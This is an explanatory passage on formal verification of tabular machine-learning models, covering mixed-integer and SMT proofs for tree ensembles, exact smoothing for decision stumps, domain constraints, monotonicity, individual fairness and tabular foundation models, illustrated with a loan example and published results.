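Many ensembles used in practice are still small or regular enough for an exact answer. Kantchelian and colleagues write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program has five parts.

1. Each threshold has a variable p, which is 1 if the altered row's value is below the threshold and 0 otherwise.
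2. If a column has several thresholds in ascending order, their variables must satisfy p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ pₖ, because a value below one threshold is also below all higher ones.
3. Each leaf has a variable that is 1 if the row reaches it. The leaf variables of each tree add up to 1, and further inequalities link them to the threshold variables along the path.
4. The scores of the chosen leaves must add up to the wrong decision.
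5. The solver minimises the distance from the original row, which it can write in terms of the threshold variables.

The system is robust at a given row if the smallest change that flips the decision is larger than the budget. The distance can be a weighted count of the changed columns, so the same program can handle simple cost budgets like those of Kireev and colleagues.

For the loan row with both thresholds at 4.5, let p₁ be 1 if the applicant has fewer than 4.5 open accounts and p₂ be 1 if the total is below 4.5. The score is then

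0.6p₁ − 0.6p₂ + 0.2.

Without the rule, the minimum score is −0.4, at p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 1. But an applicant with fewer than 4.5 accounts in total must also have fewer than 4.5 open, so the rule becomes p₂ ≤ p₁. The score then can't fall below 0.2.

Categories are just as easy. If three yes-or-no columns represent homeowner, tenant and other, exactly two must be zero, and one equation states this.

Kantchelian and colleagues solved the program for an ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 4 that distinguishes handwritten 2s from 6s. They then trained a second ensemble of 1,000 trees, of depth 6, on altered images. The second ensemble tolerated changes to more pixels, but the solver had not finished after a day. It also became easier to fool with small changes spread over many pixels, so training against one distance gave no protection under another.

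### Faster bounds from overlapping boxes

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, use the fact that every leaf corresponds to a box of rows. For a single tree, their verifier finds the nearest box with a different decision, and its running time is proportional to the size of the tree.

For an ensemble, the method discards leaves whose boxes lie outside the permitted region and links two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. If every pair in a group of boxes overlaps, all the boxes share at least one row. In any one column, the interval that starts last overlaps every other interval, so all of them must end after it starts, and they share the values just beyond that point. The same reasoning applies to each column separately. A choice of one leaf per tree is therefore possible exactly when all the chosen leaves are linked to one another,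 forming what mathematicians call a clique.

The exact worst case is the clique with the lowest total score, but finding it can take too long. Chen and colleagues therefore split the trees into groups of two to four, list all the cliques within each group, and merge the group into one larger tree whose leaves are those cliques. Adding up the worst leaf of each merged tree gives a better lower bound than doing the same with the original trees. Further rounds of merging improve the bound, and it is sound no matter when the program stops.

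The next table compares this bound with the exact solver on ordinarily trained boosted trees. Every data feature ranges from 0 to 1 and may change by the same amount. The times are averages per data row, and the last column shows how much of the true radius the method certified.

| Data | Columns | Trees | Exact solver | Merged-tree bound | Share of true radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 20 | 0.06 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 86% |
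| Forest cover | 54 | 80 | 355 seconds | 3.4 seconds | 79% |
| Web spam | 254 | 100 | 47 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 66% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 28 | 300 | 68 minutes | 1.3 seconds | 79% |

On HIGGS, moving every column by an average of 0.28% of its range was enough to flip a decision. A search found flips only at about 1.5%, so it overestimated the model's robustness by a factor of roughly five. Training for robustness raised the true figure to 0.84%, while accuracy on unchanged rows fell from 76.0% to 70.9%.

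*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) points out that each round of merging is exponentially harder, so the method stalls after a few steps. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports verification times between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mainly on the data, and finds that they grow exponentially with the size of the model. Boosted trees seemed easier to verify than random forests, which average many independently trained trees, but the models that were fastest to verify were also less robust.

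### Putting domain constraints into the proof

Chen and colleagues' method accepts any box, but a box can't represent a rule that relates two columns. In the loan example, the leaf for at least 5 open accounts and the leaf for at most 4 total accounts overlap because they restrict different columns. A program can delete the link between them, since no valid row reaches both. Deleting impossible links keeps the bound sound, but it may not remove every impossible combination of leaves when a rule involves three or more columns. For example, if at most two of three columns may be positive, any two can still be positive together, so all the links remain.

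General solvers accept domain constraints directly. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver determines whether a formula combining logic and arithmetic has a solution. The tester writes the trees as nested if-then-else statements, adds the domain constraints, and asks for a row to which the trees give the wrong response. The solver either returns such a row or proves that none exists. The "and", "or" and linear comparisons in the grammar of Simonetto and colleagues are easy to encode this way.

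Some computed columns can also be expressed as linear constraints, although their formulas look nonlinear. A tree only compares the debt-to-income ratio with thresholds such as 0.4. If income is positive, the ratio is below 0.4 exactly when debt is below 0.4 times income, which is a linear condition. The instalment is proportional to the amount borrowed if the rate and term are fixed. If the rate can vary as well, the formula is no longer linear, so the tester has to run one proof per permitted rate or use a slower solver.

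A rule that is too strict is more dangerous than a missing rule because it can make a false claim provable. For example, if the rules cap the number of accounts at 40, the proof doesn't cover a real applicant who has 45. A missing rule can only make the proof harder or produce a counterexample that no applicant could match, and a person can then add the rule.

### Exact voting for stumps

Smoothing also works better on tables. For text, the tester has to estimate the vote from a sample of altered copies. In *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) calculate the vote exactly for ensembles of decision stumps on tabular data. They add random noise to each numeric column independently. Each stump reads only one column, so the columns' contributions to the total score are also independent.

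For each column in turn, the program finds the probability that the noisy value falls between each pair of neighbouring thresholds. It then updates a table of the probability of every total score so far. The number of combinations grows exponentially, but many of them have the same total. Rounding each stump's scores to a grid of about 100 levels keeps the table small. The final table gives the exact share p of noisy copies that receive the winning decision, and with two possible decisions the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p).

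Suppose the noise on the two account counts has a standard deviation σ of 2 and both thresholds are stored as 4.5. The noise pushes open accounts from 4 to above 4.5 with a probability of 40.1%, and total accounts from 5 to below 4.5 with the same probability. A refusal requires both changes, so it occurs with probability 0.401² = 16.1%. The remaining 83.9% gives a certified radius of 1.98. The farthest valid variations, such as (3, 4), are √2 ≈ 1.41 away, so the certificate covers all valid variations.

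It also covers the impossible row (5, 4), which the original ensemble refuses but the smoothed model approves with 64% of the vote. As with text, the certificate applies only to the smoothed model, but smoothing here doesn't need thousands of calls per decision. On images of digits, one exact evaluation took less than a thousandth of a second, and the average certified radius was 33% larger than with 100,000 random samples.

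### One certificate for numbers and categories

Horváth and colleagues add no noise to categorical columns. For each of these columns, the program calculates how far the score could fall if the category changed to its worst value. If up to r of the columns may change, it subtracts the sum of the r largest falls from every total in the table. The certificate then covers any change to up to r categorical columns combined with numeric changes within the radius.

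The table shows results for the Credit data set, which has seven categorical columns, and the Adult data set, which has eight. Each figure is the share of rows that the model classifies correctly with a certificate, averaged over the two classes so that both count equally.

| Categories that may change | Credit, numbers fixed | Credit, numeric distance 0.5 | Adult, numbers fixed | Adult, numeric distance 0.5 |
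|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.1% | 67.3% | 77.5% | 68.1% |
| 1 | 52.7% | 41.7% | 66.0% | 53.9% |
| 2 | 29.3% | 23.8% | 51.4% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 7.8% | 36.7% | 24.1% |

A system that gave everyone the same answer would score 50% at every distance. On Credit, allowing one category to change lowers the model's score almost to that level. This isn't necessarily a fault, because some categories should affect a loan decision. A tester could restrict each column to plausible recording errors and take the worst value among those, without changing the rest of the calculation.

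Using categorical columns also made the models less dependent on the numeric ones. On Credit, a model that used only the numeric columns had a certified accuracy of 33.3% at a numeric distance of 0.5, about half that of the model that used both kinds.

The method relies on each stump using only one column. It extends to a single deeper tree but not to an arbitrary ensemble of deeper trees, because the scores of two trees that share columns are no longer independent.

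### Image verifiers on tabular networks

A neural network that takes table rows as input has the same kinds of layers as an image classifier, so interval bounds, linear relaxation and complete solvers all apply to it. If only one numeric column varies, the rows form a straight segment, like the latent path between two faces. The exact methods for such paths also apply here, without a generator, because every point on the segment is itself a table row. The segment stays straight if the loan amount varies and the instalment changes in proportion to it. If income varies, the debt-to-income ratio follows a curve, which the verifier has to enclose.

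Interval bounds can't use a rule between columns, because a box treats the columns as independent. Linear relaxation can. Suppose it has shown that approval leads by at least

0.2 + 0.5(total accounts − open accounts).

Over the whole box, the minimum is −0.3, again at the impossible point with 5 open accounts out of 4. Under the rule, the difference in brackets is never negative, so the lead is at least 0.2 and the proof succeeds. In general, the verifier minimises the linear bound over all points that satisfy the rules, by solving a linear program instead of checking the worst corner. Complete solvers such as Marabou already handle linear constraints, so a linear rule can be added as another constraint.

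Categories and small whole numbers need no relaxation if they form few combinations. The tester can fix each combination and run a separate proof over the remaining columns. For the loan row, eight proofs would cover every valid pair of counts over any stated range of incomes. Two categorical columns with five and four values would need 20 proofs. With ten such columns, there are usually too many combinations to prove separately, so the solver has to search over the categories too.

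### Monotonicity

All the proofs so far start from one known row. A bank may also want to know that a higher income never hurts any applicant, including future ones. The tester can prove this by giving a solver two copies of the model. Let i and i′ be two incomes and r all the columns that don't depend on income. The solver looks for values such that

i ≤ i′ and f(i, r) > f(i′, r).

Each copy has to recompute columns such as the debt ratio from its own income. If the verifier finds no counterexample, the score never falls when income rises. This is slightly stronger than the specification requires, because a lower score doesn't always change the decision.

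The verifier must use the same unchanged features r for both copies of the model throughout its calculation. Take the score 2i − d, where income i and debt d both range from 0 to 10. Each copy can score anything from −10 to 20, so separate interval bounds can't rule out a higher income lowering the score by as much as 30. If the verifier instead writes i′ as i + a, with a at least 0, the debts cancel and the score rises by 2a. Verifiers for neural networks have to preserve this kind of link between the copies through every layer.

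*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) applied such proofs to models that predict whether the ground will spread sideways in an earthquake. The data describe 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake in four columns, and the ground did not spread at 58% of the sites. One of the four specifications required that stronger shaking never lower the predicted risk. Another required the model to predict no spreading where groundwater is deeper than 5 metres. The last two required it to predict no spreading where shaking is weak and the site is far from a riverbank or similar edge, and one of these applied only to flat ground.

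An ordinary XGBoost model was 82.5% accurate and violated all four rules. Training programs can force the score to be monotone in a column, which made the model satisfy the shaking rule but lowered its accuracy to 69.3%. The model still violated rules that combine several columns. Monotone training controls only whether the score rises or falls with a column, so a score that falls steadily can still be too high beyond 5 metres. Similarly, monotone training would not guarantee that a bank's model refuses everyone with a debt ratio above 0.4.

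A second type of model, with monotone constraints on all four columns, satisfied three of the specifications at 67.2% accuracy. None of the 33 versions that Kumar tried satisfied all four specifications with accuracy above 80%. Only four training sites met the condition about weak shaking and distance, so a model can break that rule with almost no effect on its measured accuracy.

### Individual fairness

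An individual fairness check compares two copies of a record that differ only in a protected column such as sex. For one applicant, the tester can change that column and run the system again. A proof is useful because it covers all possible applicants, but covering them all makes the problem hard even for decision stumps.

Suppose one value in the sex column adds 0.1 to the score and the other subtracts 0.1. The decision depends on sex only if the other columns total between −0.1 and 0.1. With hundreds of stumps, finding a combination whose total falls in this narrow range resembles the subset-sum problem, which is known to be hard. *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of sensitivity in tree ensembles, and *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues,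 2026) proves that detecting it is NP-hard even for trees of depth 1.

Varshney and colleagues nevertheless handled ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8 by combining mixed-integer and SMT methods. They also restricted the solver to pairs close to the data. This avoids counterexamples such as a 20-year-old with 25 years of experience, which earlier methods could return. However, if the restricted search finds nothing, an unfair pair may still exist among unusual applicants.

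A single unfair pair shows little about how common the problem is, so Naik and colleagues count the regions between thresholds in which a change to the protected column can move the score by more than a stated amount. In their small example with two columns and four thresholds, two of the nine regions meet this condition. For larger models, their program, XCount, estimates the count to within 10% with 90% confidence. On ensembles of 10 to 100 trees, it solved 1,552 of 3,194 test cases within 30 minutes each, while the next best method solved 721.

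Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could limit sensitivity to at most 1% of the input space. But one region of that space may contain thousands of applicants and another none, so the share of regions affected may differ from the share of applicants affected. Their tests also let the protected value cross only one threshold at a time. If a model has thresholds at ages 30, 40 and 50, the tests compare a 35-year-old with a 45-year-old but not with a 55-year-old.

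Neural networks almost always fail a strict version of the requirement. The score changes continuously, so if the protected column has any effect, some applicant close enough to the boundary will usually get a different decision. Testers therefore count only pairs in which both decisions have high confidence, or report how much of the input space is fair. Naik and colleagues describe one method that extends a robustness verifier to compare pairs over all inputs, and another that removes inactive units before passing the network to an SMT solver. A third reports the percentages of inputs it can prove fair or unfair, and leaves the rest undecided when it stops.

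### Tabular foundation models

Nobody seems to have published a robustness certificate for a tabular foundation model yet. These models are large transformers, for which layer-by-layer bounds are usually too loose. According to *Closing the Context Gap* (2026), TabPFN-3 processes the labelled example rows and the new applications together in a single pass through 24 blocks. The available evidence comes from tests. For example, *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) measures how noisy columns and wrong labels affect TabPFN.

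The model's output depends on both the new application x and the example rows C, so a certificate has to state which of them may vary. If C is fixed, the model is an ordinary function of x, and a bank can test all eight versions of the loan row. For larger variation sets, the bank can use randomised smoothing, but it would have to estimate the vote by sampling because the exact calculation works only for decision stumps.

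Such a certificate is no longer valid once the bank adds, corrects or removes an example row, since any of these changes can affect every later decision. The hardened contexts described earlier use the same effect to change a model's decisions through the example rows alone.

The argument behind random masking of words suggests one way to cover changes to C. The bank could run the model many times, each time with a random 100 of its 10,000 example rows, and take a majority vote. If ten of the rows are wrong, a random selection contains none of them about 90.4% of the time. Correcting those ten rows can therefore change a decision's share of the vote by at most 9.6 percentage points, so a decision with more than 59.6% of the vote will not change. But *Closing the Context Gap* notes that these models' performance depends heavily on the number of examples, so a model that sees only 100 at a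 time may be much less accurate.
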